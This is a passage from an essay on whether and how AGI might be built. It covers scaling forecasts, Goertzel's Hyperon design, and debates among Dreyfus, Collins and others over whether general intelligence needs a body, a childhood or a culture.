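The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that the computing power a dollar buys grows exponentially. If it doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in 20 years and a millionfold in 40. Kurzweil estimated that a computer would need roughly 10¹⁶ calculations per second to match what a brain does. He expected brain research to supply the software and predicted human-level AI by 2030.

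The forecast isn't very sensitive to the estimate of the brain's power, which critics often attack. If Kurzweil's figure were a thousand times too low, the hardware would arrive only ten doublings later, or 20 years at this rate.

The assumption about software is much weaker. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms and that nobody had come close. He said most neuroscientists seemed to find Kurzweil's hopes for brain emulation too optimistic. Earlier forecasts gave him reason to be careful. The statistician I. J. Good had predicted an "ultraintelligent" machine by 2000, and in 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young writer on AI, arrived at a date of 2021 by extrapolating hardware trends, a forecast he later disowned. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

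Neural networks have weakened this objection. When programmers had to write the rules, a faster computer only ran the same inadequate rules faster. A network learns its own way of doing a task during training, so more computing power can produce better software as well as run it.

### Learning systems that improve with scale

How much better? In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how badly language models of different sizes predicted text. They found that the error *L* fell smoothly as the computing power *C* used in training increased, approximately as

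*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05).

Ten times as much computing power multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, an 11% reduction. The next 11% reduction requires another tenfold increase. This is expensive, but developers could predict fairly reliably what they would get for their money, which is rare in AI.

The argument from scale is that models have kept gaining abilities as their makers put in more computing power and data, and that if this continues they will eventually match people at nearly everything. The scaling formula alone doesn't support that conclusion, because it predicts how well a model will guess the next word, not when it will be able to run a company or design an experiment.

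The better evidence is what happened. The writer Benjamin Todd argued in 2025 that four things were driving progress and would keep working through 2028:

- *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text;
- reinforcement learning;
- more computing time for each problem;
- *scaffolding*, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd found that all four were still working and that AI had improved faster than he had predicted. Over the previous 18 months, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting political events, had been too cautious. Leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it would probably happen in six to 18 months.

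This is strong evidence against predictions made in early 2025 that progress was about to stop. It is weaker evidence that progress will reach AGI, because a trend can last for years and still level off before then.

### Goertzel's theory of mind

Goertzel was optimistic long before these trends were clear. He traces the core of his view to his first year of high school, when he read Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and, as he told Shapira, came across the idea that the mind is a collection of patterns. He calls his own version of this idea *patternism* in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021).

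In this theory, a pattern is a way of representing something more simply. A thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1 contain a strong pattern, because "write 01 five hundred times" is much shorter than the digits. A mind is the set of patterns in an intelligent system and between that system and whatever it interacts with. It recognises patterns in the world and in itself, especially those linking actions to the goals they achieve. Patterns compete, combine and produce new ones, and attention to one spreads to others that have occurred with it before. Goertzel describes intelligence, in part, as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments.

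If a mind is made of patterns, it doesn't need neurons, because a computer can contain patterns too. A critic would object that almost anything complicated contains patterns, so Goertzel has to explain which ones make a mind. He also admits that philosophy isn't much help with detailed design decisions.

Goertzel's theory has room for some of Dreyfus's ideas. As a young man, Goertzel thought it absurd to type in all the knowledge that human thinking requires. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), by Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, cites Walter Freeman's research on smell, which Dreyfus thought might explain how animals avoid the frame problem. Goertzel sees Freeman's attractors as another kind of pattern that a machine might have.

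### Cognitive synergy

Goertzel thinks a system with limited time and memory needs several kinds of knowledge, including facts, skills, memories of events, goals, and a sense of what deserves attention. Each kind has its own learning method, and every method gets stuck at times. When one does, another can use its partial results to help it continue, which Goertzel calls *cognitive synergy*.

Goertzel (2017), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, expresses the idea as an inequality between the costs of different routes to a result. In simplified form, asking for help pays when

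cost of translating the problem + cost of solving it elsewhere + cost of translating the answer back < cost of carrying on alone.

Suppose a logical search would take another 1,000 steps, but a learning program could find the answer in 100. The problem must be translated for the learning program, and the answer translated back. If each translation takes 50 steps, the total is 200, and using the learning program is worthwhile. If each takes 500, the total is 1,100, and the logical search should continue without it. Combining methods this way therefore helps only when translation takes few steps, which is why Goertzel wants all the methods to share one way of storing knowledge.

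### How Hyperon would work

Goertzel and his collaborators have built a series of systems along these lines: Webmind from 1997, the Novamente Cognition Engine from 2001, OpenCog from 2008, and now OpenCog Hyperon. They designed Hyperon almost from scratch because OpenCog was too slow and hard to use.

Hyperon's shared store is the *Atomspace*, a network of items and links. A link can join any number of items and can also point to other links, so the system can store a statement about a statement. If the Atomspace contains "Sam is a frog" and "Sophia is a robot", a program in Hyperon's own language, MeTTa, can search for every *x* such that "*x* is a robot" and get Sophia. MeTTa programs are stored in the Atomspace too, so Hyperon can examine and rewrite them as it would any other knowledge.

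Several methods work on this network at once:

| Method | What it does | Help it gets from others |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic logic | Draws uncertain conclusions from stored knowledge | Attention values show which lines of reasoning to drop |
| Procedure learning | Varies small programs and keeps those that work best | Logic brings in past experience, and simulations test candidates cheaply |
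| Attention allocation | Spreads importance along links | Logic finds new links |
| Concept creation | Blends or groups existing ideas | Logic judges whether a new concept is useful |

Dreyfus's racetrack example is a good test of how these would work together. When a horse sneezes, the item for sneezing gets a high importance value, some of which spreads to "allergy" and from there to "goldenrod". Working memory consists only of items above a threshold, so the system starts reasoning about goldenrod without checking the jockey's birthday or the colour of the fence. The logic then needs data on how sneezing horses usually perform. If eight out of ten have lost, it stores a 0.8 probability of losing with low confidence, whereas 800 out of 1,000 would give the same probability with much higher confidence. If there are no figures, the system can use another method to look for a pattern in old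 races.

This proposal addresses the relevance problem because the system never has to go through everything it knows. Dreyfus would ask how the links got the right strengths, and why importance spreads from the sneeze to goldenrod rather than to tissues or pepper. Goertzel answers that the system learns this from experience and inference. That might work, but the 2023 description says only that its designers suspect the synergies are critical for advanced AGI.

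Alexey Potapov, one of Hyperon's main developers, named two large challenges. The Atomspace would have to hold at least as much information as a language model takes in during training and avoid the brittleness of older symbolic systems. At that time, a proof-of-concept distributed version of the Atomspace ran on five servers.

### Why had AGI not arrived by 2012?

In 2012, Deutsch and Goertzel both believed that AGI was possible, but they disagreed about why nobody had built it. Deutsch thought the field had made no progress in sixty years because it had the wrong philosophy. Following Karl Popper, he held that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising them. He thought that trying to build a mind that turns experiences and rewards into ideas was like treating infections by balancing the body's humours.

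He still thought AGI might be a single idea away, because the information that lets humans but not apes create explanations must lie in the relatively few differences between their DNA. But those differences account only for the step from an ape to a human. A chimpanzee can already see, climb, remember and learn from others, and a computer starts with none of these abilities.

Goertzel replied the same year in an essay, where he blamed the delay on weak computers, a lack of money, and above all the difficulty of getting many different parts to work closely together, as the parts of the brain have evolved to do. He didn't think a philosophical breakthrough was missing.

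Later events support Goertzel on computers and money, since both grew enormously and so did the abilities of AI. They give less support to his third reason, because the largest gains came from training big networks on huge amounts of data, not from carefully joining different methods. Deutsch can resist both points. In a later talk, which Deutsch and Siskin summarise in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he maintained that progress in AI isn't progress in AGI. Fjelland takes the same view of narrow AI, but Deutsch also called AGI inevitable.

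### What language models lack

In 2023 Goertzel compared language models with a standard account of the parts of the human mind and found that the models lacked many of those parts or had only weak versions of them. The models had no lifelong memory of events. They could describe a procedure but had trouble with complicated plans, and they didn't keep track of their own performance. GPT-4, for example, repeatedly gave wrong factors for a large number without concluding that it couldn't factor numbers of that size. The models also continued whatever text they were given and had no goals of their own, whereas a person takes on a goal because it fits into their life.

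Potapov noted that an image generator can draw a convincing "cat dragon" by mixing visual features. He thought such a network, given basic facts about spacecraft and gravity, could not work out how a ship uses a planet's pull to change course, because that kind of understanding requires combining ideas, not just visual features.

Goertzel cited Dale Schuurmans, who showed that an existing language model with an external memory could imitate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. In principle, then, a language model with enough memory can do whatever any computer can. But Goertzel doubted that improving such models bit by bit was practical, because he thought it would take more computing power than anyone could realistically get.

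Some of Goertzel's account of what language models lack is now out of date. He described an app that would find background music for an advertisement, and wrote that a system that could build it from a single request would be a step closer to AGI. Coding agents now build apps like that. He also thought advanced mathematics required kinds of computation that language models could do only with extensions or in very unnatural ways.

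The part about memory has held up better. In April 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, still named continuous learning, memory and reliable reasoning as unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

### Goertzel's forecasts

In *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, Goertzel (2026) wrote that AGI was possible that year but not probable, and that his best guess was 2027 or 2028. In the interview with Shapira, his date was 2029. The ten years in the title of his talk from around 2007 would have ended in about 2017, so his expected date is now ten to twelve years later than it was nearly two decades ago. But the gap has shrunk from ten years to three or fewer, so he isn't repeating the old pattern in which AGI always stays the same distance away. His current forecast can also be checked soon.

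Apart from AGI, his boldest prediction for 2026 was that AI would contribute to mathematical problems that had been open for decades, possibly including the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. He was proved right in September when, according to Live Science, OpenAI published a solution, found by about 10,000 AI agents in 88 hours, to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about how fluids flow.

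Some of his other predictions are hard to score. He predicted that AI systems would make art of "genuine novelty" that would surprise their builders, but didn't say how to tell whether this had happened. He also expected models that use symbolic tools to reason about company data to give businesses reliable answers, but didn't say how reliable they would have to be.

### Scale, hybrids or copies

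Optimists who agree that AGI is coming can disagree about how to build it. Kurzweil put his hopes in copying the brain. Chalmers thought that learning or artificial evolution was more promising than writing the program directly. Supporters of scale expect today's methods to be enough if developers keep improving all of them. As recently as January 2026, Goertzel said that scaling up current language models probably wouldn't produce AGI. He favours hybrids such as Hyperon, in which a language model handles language and supplies patterns while other methods do most of the abstract thinking. He also mentions Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who is working on systems that learn a model of the world. LeCun once called language models an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI.

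The mathematical results of 2026 are awkward for Goertzel's side of this argument because agents that run on language models produced them. He could answer that the agents had help from a symbolic system, the proof checker that confirmed every step of the Navier–Stokes proof. But in 2023 he counted a system as a language model even if it used outside tools, as long as the language model did most of the work and coordinated the rest.

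Goertzel also admitted that no precise line separates a language model with a few additions from a new design that contains a language model. Developers keep adding memory stores, planning software and tools, most of which he had listed as likely improvements. If one of these systems becomes an AGI, Goertzel will be able to call it a hybrid, even though supporters of scale will credit scaling.

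## Does general intelligence need a body?

Whether AGI comes from scaling, a hybrid design or a copied brain, its makers will have to decide whether to give it a body. Dreyfus complained that AI researchers had dismissed the question, like a long line of philosophers from Plato to Descartes who thought the body got in the way of intelligence. People who say that AGI needs a body may mean any of three things:

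- A body is *useful*: a machine with one learns faster or more easily.
- A body is *necessary*: a machine without one can never be generally intelligent.
- A *humanlike* body is necessary: wheels and a camera won't do.

Dreyfus thought a machine would need something close to a humanlike body to be generally intelligent, while Goertzel thinks only that a body is useful. A single AGI without a body would refute Dreyfus's view but not Goertzel's, since a body might still have helped its makers build it sooner. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) reviews evidence that people's concepts grew out of sensing and moving, and finds it convincing, but concludes that it does not show that general intelligence requires a body.

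The word "body" also has several meanings. Language models run on physical computers, but Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, calls them disembodied because they don't deal continuously with a lasting world from one place in it. For example, a language model can stop for an hour between two words and then carry on exactly as it would have, while a cook who stopped for that long would let the pan boil over. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, also count having a simulated body in a virtual world as embodiment. *LLMs and the ZPD* (2026) suggests that embodiment is less about having a body than about acting in a situation. By that standard, a coding agent that runs a program and reacts to the error message may already be a little embodied. Looser definitions are easier for AI to meet, but they are further from what Dreyfus had in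 mind, which was a body that can get hurt.

### Apples, and fourteen kinds of "in"

Goertzel (2004), in *Post-Embodied AI*, calls embodiment "valuable but not necessary" for general intelligence. He thinks it connects words to the world, trains habits of reasoning, and makes the system much easier to teach.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the problem of connecting words to the world the symbol grounding problem. A symbolic program of the 1970s might contain the statement ON(BRICK_2, BRICK_3), meaning that one brick is on top of another. The program could make plans with such statements, but only the programmer connected BRICK_3 with an actual brick. Defining BRICK_3 with more symbols wouldn't supply that connection. Harnad compared this to trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

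In Goertzel's example, a program with no senses can connect the word "apple" only to other words and database records. A robot that can see, smell and throw apples also picks up thousands of things that people know but rarely say, such as how long and how curved the stems tend to be, or how the bitterness of an unripe apple differs from that of other fruit. Goertzel thinks engineers could in principle write all this down, but that it would be a terrible chore. By his test, a successful system should be able to tell apples from other things, draw sensible conclusions about them, and use them in metaphors as fluently as a person does.

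Prepositions are harder. Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense as logical statements, separately defined 14 senses of "in". Goertzel thought that none of them quite captured what people mean. Someone who has put keys in a pocket, milk in tea and a foot in a shoe has thousands of examples to compare with a new case. On his account, abstract definitions like Cyc's are the top of a pyramid of patterns, with sights and movements at the bottom. The definition is enough to answer some questions, but others require the examples lower down.

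Dreyfus could agree with nearly all of this. He and Goertzel disagree about what the robot gains from its experience with apples. Goertzel describes grounding as a large collection of common-sense facts, most of them too tedious to state. If he is right, a body is one way to collect them, and there could be others. Dreyfus thought know-how isn't made of facts, so supplying facts another way couldn't replace it.

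### How much to tell the machine

Goertzel's compromise was to give a system a body and also tell it as much as possible. Suppose someone tells it that Ben gave Izabela the ball. To work out that Izabela now has the ball, it needs a rule such as "after X gives Y to Z, Z has Y", which someone can also tell it. It also needs to work out that Ben no longer has the ball, though if he had given Izabela a cold, he might still have the cold. The programmer could add a rule that solid objects leave the giver, but that rule would need exceptions too. Goertzel proposed stating the simple rule and letting the system learn the exceptions by watching people give each other things. This is easier than learning everything from scratch, because the system only has to adjust a pattern it already has.

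He called the result "post-embodied" because such a mind would have a body but also know a great deal that it hadn't learned through that body. He admitted that the plan could fail if what the system learned from its senses didn't match what it learned from language. A creature that learns to speak by living develops both kinds of knowledge together, but engineers would have to make them fit.

A body also gives a learner practice. Goertzel considered crossing a room to fetch a cup excellent training for planning in general, because it involves a goal, several smaller goals and constant correction. Keeping track of one's limbs is practice for keeping track of one's thoughts, which a system must do to improve itself. He insisted that each of these skills could be learned in some other way, but a learner with a body learns them all together.

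Goertzel didn't think the body had to be humanlike. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, learned language from a teacher who traced letters on her hand, and became an articulate writer. Goertzel took this to show that touch matters more than sight, and said he would rather build a robot with sensitive skin all over than one with a camera and a few bump sensors. He accepted that a mind with wheels or sonar would see the world differently from people and would never think quite as they do. That difference matters if the goal is a humanlike mind, but a machine doesn't need a humanlike mind to be as capable as a person.

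Developments since 2004 more strongly support Goertzel's claim that a body isn't necessary than his claim about how useful it is. He expected teaching by conversation alone to be "very, very painfully slow", and thought it would be foolish to try to create an AGI with no body. He also thought a system would need some common sense to understand the internet text it was supposed to learn common sense from, so he suggested supplying some in simple English first. Developers of language models skipped that step, and their networks learned grammar and a good deal of common sense together from ordinary text. These models are roughly in the position of Harnad's student of Chinese, but they learn from a far larger and more varied collection of text than a dictionary.

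### Who has to eat the banana?

Tan and Jaiswal argue that written language isn't enough for general intelligence, because it leaves out most of the world it describes. "Pork belly can be eaten" is true only if someone has cooked it, it hasn't gone off, and the eater's religion and allergies permit it. Listing every condition would make the sentence useless. Similarly, they say, any explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat eventually relies on people having eaten bananas of a similar colour without getting ill.

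That seems right, but the people who ate the bananas don't have to be the ones who answer the question. Most people know, without having tried one, that death cap mushrooms are deadly. So the example shows only that *somebody* needed a body, not that every intelligent system needs one.

Their point about planning is better. A robot can't plan a route across a building without knowing whether it is feasible, and that depends on the robot's height and how much weight the floor will bear. But architects work out such things for other people's bodies and for lorries.

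The last part of their argument is about what would persuade researchers. They think researchers have no agreed test for AGI, so whether a system qualifies is a matter of judgement, and that most careful researchers wouldn't be convinced until a robot had coped with the uncontrolled real world for a long time. This prediction may be correct, though language models convinced Chen and colleagues less than three years later. But it isn't a reason to think that a system without a robot lacks the abilities in question.

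### Madeleine

A person who had learned about the world with as little help from a body as possible would be a good test case for the dispute. Lenat thought he had found one in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat*, a book of case histories by the neurologist Oliver Sacks.

Madeleine J. entered a hospital near New York in 1980, in her sixtieth year. She had been blind from birth and had cerebral palsy. Her family had always done everything for her, so she had never fed herself, and she called her hands "useless godforsaken lumps of dough". She couldn't read braille. Sacks expected to find her mentally impaired, but found her witty, eloquent and extremely well read, thanks to recordings and people who read to her.

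A television programme that cut between interviews with the two men presented Madeleine as an answer to Dreyfus's claim that an intelligence needs a body. If she could learn common sense from books, perhaps Cyc could too.

Dreyfus replied that Madeleine was nothing like a computer. She had physical and emotional feelings, a lifetime's experience of conversation, and a body that had an inside and an outside and could be moved around by other people. She could therefore imagine what the people in her books were doing and feeling. Dreyfus thought readers need this ability even for simple sentences, and used one of Lenat's own examples: "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." If the second sentence is instead "She pressed her nose up against it", "it" refers to the window. Dreyfus suggested that readers know this because they can imagine trying to get closer to something behind glass,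 without consulting any facts about dogs and windows.

Sacks's account gives each side some support. His tests showed that Madeleine's hands could feel light touch, pain and warmth, so she had sensations all her life and is a poor stand-in for a machine with none. But her later progress helps Lenat. Sacks asked the nurses to occasionally leave her food slightly out of reach. One day she got impatient, reached out and found a bagel, which was the first thing she had ever done with her hands. At first she identified objects by reasoning from what she had heard about them. She worked out that an object was a fork, for example, because it was long and flat with several sharp points. Soon she recognised things at once, and within a year she was known locally as a sculptor.

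She had learned enough about forks from words to work out that she was holding one, but not enough to recognise it immediately. She learned to do that quickly once she began to use her hands. Her case is good evidence that a person can acquire common sense without sight or working hands, but she still had a body, so it can't show what would happen without one.

Language models now easily identify what Mary pressed her nose against in Dreyfus's example. People may do this by imagining the scene, but the models evidently do it another way.

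### Learning a trade by talking about it

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, took Lenat's side for different reasons. In 1972 he began studying physicists who search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time, and he spent decades among them. He never did their work, but he learned to talk about it so well that he could pass as one of them. In 2006, *Nature* described a test in which nine specialists compared his answers to technical questions with those of a gravitational-wave physicist. Seven couldn't tell who was the physicist, and the other two chose Collins.

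Collins uses the term *interactional expertise* for fluency in the language of a field without the ability to practise it. In *Interactional Imogen*, Collins (2020) argues that science couldn't function without it. A large physics project has many kinds of specialist, each able to do only one or two of the jobs. They can coordinate because they learn to understand each other's work by talking. An outsider who has learned to talk like them may therefore lack only one practical skill that any given member of the team has.

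But nobody learns to ride a bicycle by discussing it. Collins also accepts that a group of people who only talked could never have developed the language of gravitational-wave physics, because somebody has to build the detectors and have something to talk about. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) argues that a group's language depends on the bodies its members have, but that one member can learn it without having such a body. For example, people have the concept of a chair because most of them have knees that bend the right way, but someone whose knees don't bend can learn the concept from the others.

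Dreyfus thought that someone who talks like a surgeon still doesn't understand surgery unless they can tell thousands of different cuts apart and judge which is appropriate. Collins replied that one could speak fluently about the value and purpose of the cuts without being able to recognise them. This disagreement is partly about the word "understand", but it has practical consequences. If Dreyfus is right, people who have never played a sport at a high level should make bad coaches, and managers of scientific projects should make bad decisions about work they can't do themselves. Collins thinks both claims are plainly false.

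The philosopher Evan Selinger raised a different objection to Collins's argument. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, accused Collins of misunderstanding embodiment, and Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins (2007) returned to the dispute in a four-part exchange, *Interactional expertise and embodiment*. Collins had shown that people who can already speak can pick up a new specialism by talking. Selinger asked how an entity with no body could become fluent in any language at all. Collins conceded that he had proved less than he thought, but maintained that the body Selinger was asking for was "vestigial". He said the interesting question was how the ability to learn from a society declines, if it does, as the body becomes more minimal. Dreyfus agreed that both had a point and repeated that full understanding requires bodily engagement.

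In *Collins's incorrect depiction of Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence*, Selinger (2008) added that Dreyfus had never meant to rule out every form of AI. Collins answered that he had taken Dreyfus's titles at face value, including "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent". Both were right, because Dreyfus's detailed arguments were narrower than his titles.

### Three senses of "body"

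By 2020 Collins had decided that his support for Lenat was "over-hasty". He began to rethink it when he imagined a person trying to learn the language of aliens with very different bodies and brains, and later saw that cats and dogs lead to the same conclusion. Many pets grow up surrounded by human conversation, but none has learned to talk. Madeleine could learn because she had a human brain, and human brains evolved along with human hands, voices and social life. She therefore benefited from her ancestors' bodies, whatever the state of her own, but a computer has no such ancestors.

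Collins now separates three things that people call "the body" and notes that Dreyfus confused the first two.

| | Madeleine | A pet cat | A language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Individual body*: can do the activities that people talk about | Mostly not | Mostly not | No |
| *Species body*: has a brain that evolved in talking, tool-using animals | Yes | No | No |
| *Generalised body*: can feel, move, and tell up from down | Yes | Yes | No |
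| Fluent in a human language | Yes | No | Yes |

When Collins wrote, it was reasonable to suspect that fluency required a species body, a generalised body or both. Language models have since become fluent with neither, which is the demonstration Selinger had asked for. Collins had allowed for this possibility when he wrote that a machine with a good enough imitation of a human brain might need no body, only immersion in conversation, and that AI researchers were in effect finding out whether anyone could build one.

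A follower of Dreyfus can still say that the models are fluent without fully understanding. The models also depend heavily on human bodily experience, since all the text they are trained on comes from people with bodies. On Collins's view of language, this dependence is no objection, because people rely on each other's experience in the same way.

### Stephen Hawking and the alien on the radio

Chen and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* that AGI already exists, dismiss the demand for a body as a prejudice that people apply only to machines. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that people would attribute intelligence to a bodiless alien that communicated by radio, or to a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and was no less intelligent for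 it.

Will Conner, a reader of the site, raised the good objection that Hawking was an embodied human being who acted on his own initiative, with technological help. Hawking had also learned to walk, talk and do physics before his illness, which doctors diagnosed when he was 21. His life shows that a person can keep a powerful mind after losing nearly all movement, but not whether a mind can develop without movement. Madeleine's case is much better evidence on that question.

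The other reader, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They can hardly object, then, that it is biased toward humans to point out a human ability their systems lack, such as controlling one's movements. They could answer that moving isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" allows for an exception. But they would then be relying on their definition, and the alien example would be irrelevant.

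The examples of the alien and the brain in a vat suggest that people would call something intelligent without first checking whether it has a body. They aren't evidence about how such a mind could come to exist. The brain, for instance, presumably developed in a human body before it was put in the vat.

Conner also suggested a better reason for thinking intelligence needs a body, that it requires adapting to feedback from one's surroundings. That is plausible, but software can get feedback too, as coding agents do when they test a program.

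### What text teaches about colour and space

If words can convey what people have learned from experience to machines that lack it, models trained on text should encode information about colour and space without having perceived either. Several researchers have measured how much of this information the models encode.

Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked OpenAI's models to rate how similar pairs of colours were, giving them only the six-character codes that web designers use. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of about 0.84 with people's ratings of the colours themselves, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The ratings also reproduced the colour wheel, in which violet sits next to red. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on images too, but the researchers found that this hadn't helped it with colour in particular. The codes do provide some of the answer, because they specify how much red, green and blue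 each colour contains.

For space, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark of MIT gave the names of nearly 40,000 places to Llama 2, a family of models that Meta trained on text. They then looked for a simple formula that would turn the numbers inside the model into each place's latitude and longitude, and tried it on places they hadn't used to find it. They scored the result with

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average position).

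The largest model scored about 0.91, so the squared errors were about 9% as large as those of the constant guess, and a typical error was about 30% as large (√0.09 = 0.3). The method worked much less well within New York City. The study shows that the model contains something like a rough world map, but not how much it uses that map when answering questions.

Dreyfus cared about the sense of what is "over there" or within reach, and of how far to stand from something to get a good grip on it, rather than the kind of space a map shows. Models learn this less well from text. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with those of thousands of people. The models' ratings were closest to people's on qualities that have little to do with the body, such as how emotionally exciting a word is. They were further off on the senses, and furthest off on movement, such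 as how strongly a word is associated with the feet or hands. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on visual qualities.

This pattern fits Collins's view that language contains much of what people know from practice but can't replace the practice. It also supports Goertzel's view that experience is useful, though the extra experience came from pictures, and a model trained on a billion photos still has no body. David Duffy, another reader of the Daily Nous article, accepted that models' spatial reasoning was limited because they worked mainly with text, but thought the weakness might be as temporary as their early trouble with arithmetic.

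### Why chess came before laundry

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He explained this contrast, now called Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for natural selection to make them extremely good at it, so people use these skills without noticing how hard they are. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it feels difficult because people aren't yet very good at it.

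The paradox helps explain why early researchers were confident, since they had begun with tasks that people find hard. It is less reliable as a forecast. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox mainly reflects which problems AI researchers have found worth working on. Recognising faces and recognising voices are ancient skills, and machines now do both very well. The supply of examples may matter more than the age of the skill. The internet has many photos and recordings of speech, but few records of how firmly to hold a wet plate.

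Robotics companies have been collecting such records and training large models on them. They usually start with a model trained on text and images from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots at work, so that it can turn a camera image and an instruction into movements. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms they had never seen before. After training in about 100 homes, the model did nearly as well in a new home as a model that had trained in that home. In November 2025 a later model made espresso drinks for 13 hours. Robots' running has improved even faster than their handling of objects. The winning robot's time in Beijing's humanoid half-marathon fell from 2 hours and 40 minutes in 2025 to about 50 minutes in 2026, faster than any human has run the distance.

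Improvising is still harder for robots. When the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid home robot, in October 2025, it planned to have human operators take over remotely for chores that Neo hadn't learned. That month Andon Labs, which tests AI systems in practical jobs, published Butter-Bench, in which a language model controls a robot vacuum cleaner and has to deliver butter to someone in an office. The model must work out which package is likely to contain the butter and notice that the person who asked for it has moved. People controlling the same robot averaged 95%, while the best model scored 40%. The models had the most trouble with planning several movements in a row and with social understanding. Newer models may well do better.

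Roboticists at Brown University (2026) conclude that language models are "calculators" for words and not truly intelligent, and that Turing was wrong to think a test of language alone could be enough to show intelligence. Robots' clumsiness counts against calling today's systems AGI under any definition that includes housework. It is weaker evidence about whether they can think, because a system that is bad at carrying household objects can still be good at law.

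If models reasoned better after learning from a body, that would be evidence that thinking itself needs one. Andon Labs also tried a model with special training in reasoning about the physical world, and it did no better at delivering the butter than models without that training. The test was small, and the training was very different from what a child learns by growing up with a body. But so far, learning from words and pictures has helped robots act more than learning from a body has helped models reason. Robots can follow instructions about objects they have never handled largely because the models that control them first learned about those objects from text and images.

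## Can a machine be brought up, or take in a culture?

Dreyfus thought computers lacked a childhood and a culture, as well as a body. Fjelland included both childhood and culture in his condition for human-like intelligence. Researchers have tried to give machines both, and Alan Turing suggested the first attempt fifteen years before Dreyfus wrote about AI.

### Turing's child machine

At the end of the article that introduced his test, Turing (1950) considered how to write a program that could pass it. He guessed that it would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate could finish in fifty years if they discarded none of their work.

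Turing wanted a faster method. He reasoned that an adult mind results from its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so a programmer could write a simpler program that imitates a child's mind, and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Nobody would get the child program right the first time, so experimenters would teach one version, see how well it learned, change it and try again. He compared this to evolution but expected it to be quicker, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a fix.

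Turing also noticed that each reward or punishment conveys only a single yes-or-no answer. Picking out one letter from 26 takes nearly five such answers, so teaching a poem of a thousand letters this way would take almost 5,000 rewards and punishments. The teacher therefore also needs a language for giving instructions. Turing wasn't worried that the machine might have no legs or eyes, because he thought Helen Keller's example showed that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

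Turing taught a few things to one simple child machine, but admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He didn't know whether to start with an abstract activity like chess or to give a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He thought people should try both approaches.

### Cog

Rodney Brooks, who had built the insect-like robots at MIT, chose the sense organs. According to Discover's *The Robot That Loves People*, he wanted to build an android, inspired by Commander Data from *Star Trek*, that would have human experiences and learn to be intelligent by interacting with the world. Work on the robot, Cog, began in 1993. Cog had a head, arms and a torso but no legs. *The cog project* (1999) lists 21 separate ways it could move, along with sight, hearing, touch, balance and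 a sense of where its limbs were.

Some of Cog's learning did resemble a baby's. MIT News reported that it learned to flick its eyes toward an object, and that the same software learned the skill again when the researchers gave it a new head that worked quite differently. Brooks (2005), in *Natural Tasking of Robots Based on Human Interaction Cues*, describes how Cog discovered its own arm by moving it and checking which movement in view matched what it felt. If Cog couldn't see where an object ended and the background began, it swept its arm through the area, because an object moves when something hits it. A person could then tell Cog the object's name. A second robot, Kismet, could tell from people's tone of voice whether they were praising it, scolding it, soothing it or trying to get its attention.

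Dreyfus wrote in 2007 that Cog had failed to achieve any of its goals and was already in a museum. That is harsh, since Cog did learn things about its body that nobody had programmed in. But it failed as an attempt to bring up a machine until it was intelligent. After about ten years, Cog could reach, poke, copy gestures and sort some objects, which is less than a two-year-old can do.

Cog's failure doesn't tell us much about whether an upbringing could work. Researchers built most of Cog's skills separately, each with its own method of learning, so it had nothing like a child's general ability to learn. Cog had a body and patient teachers, but Turing's plan also required a good child program.

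### A preschool for machines

*AGI Preschool* (Bugaj and Goertzel, 2009) proposed teaching and testing early systems in something like a nursery school, set in an online virtual world. Goertzel thought it would be fairly easy to recognise human-level AGI but much harder to measure progress toward it. The Turing test doesn't measure that progress, because a program as clever as a four-year-old would probably fail it, and so would a program with no intelligence. Goertzel wanted the preschool tests to cover several kinds of intelligence, so that a system couldn't do well by being good at only one thing.

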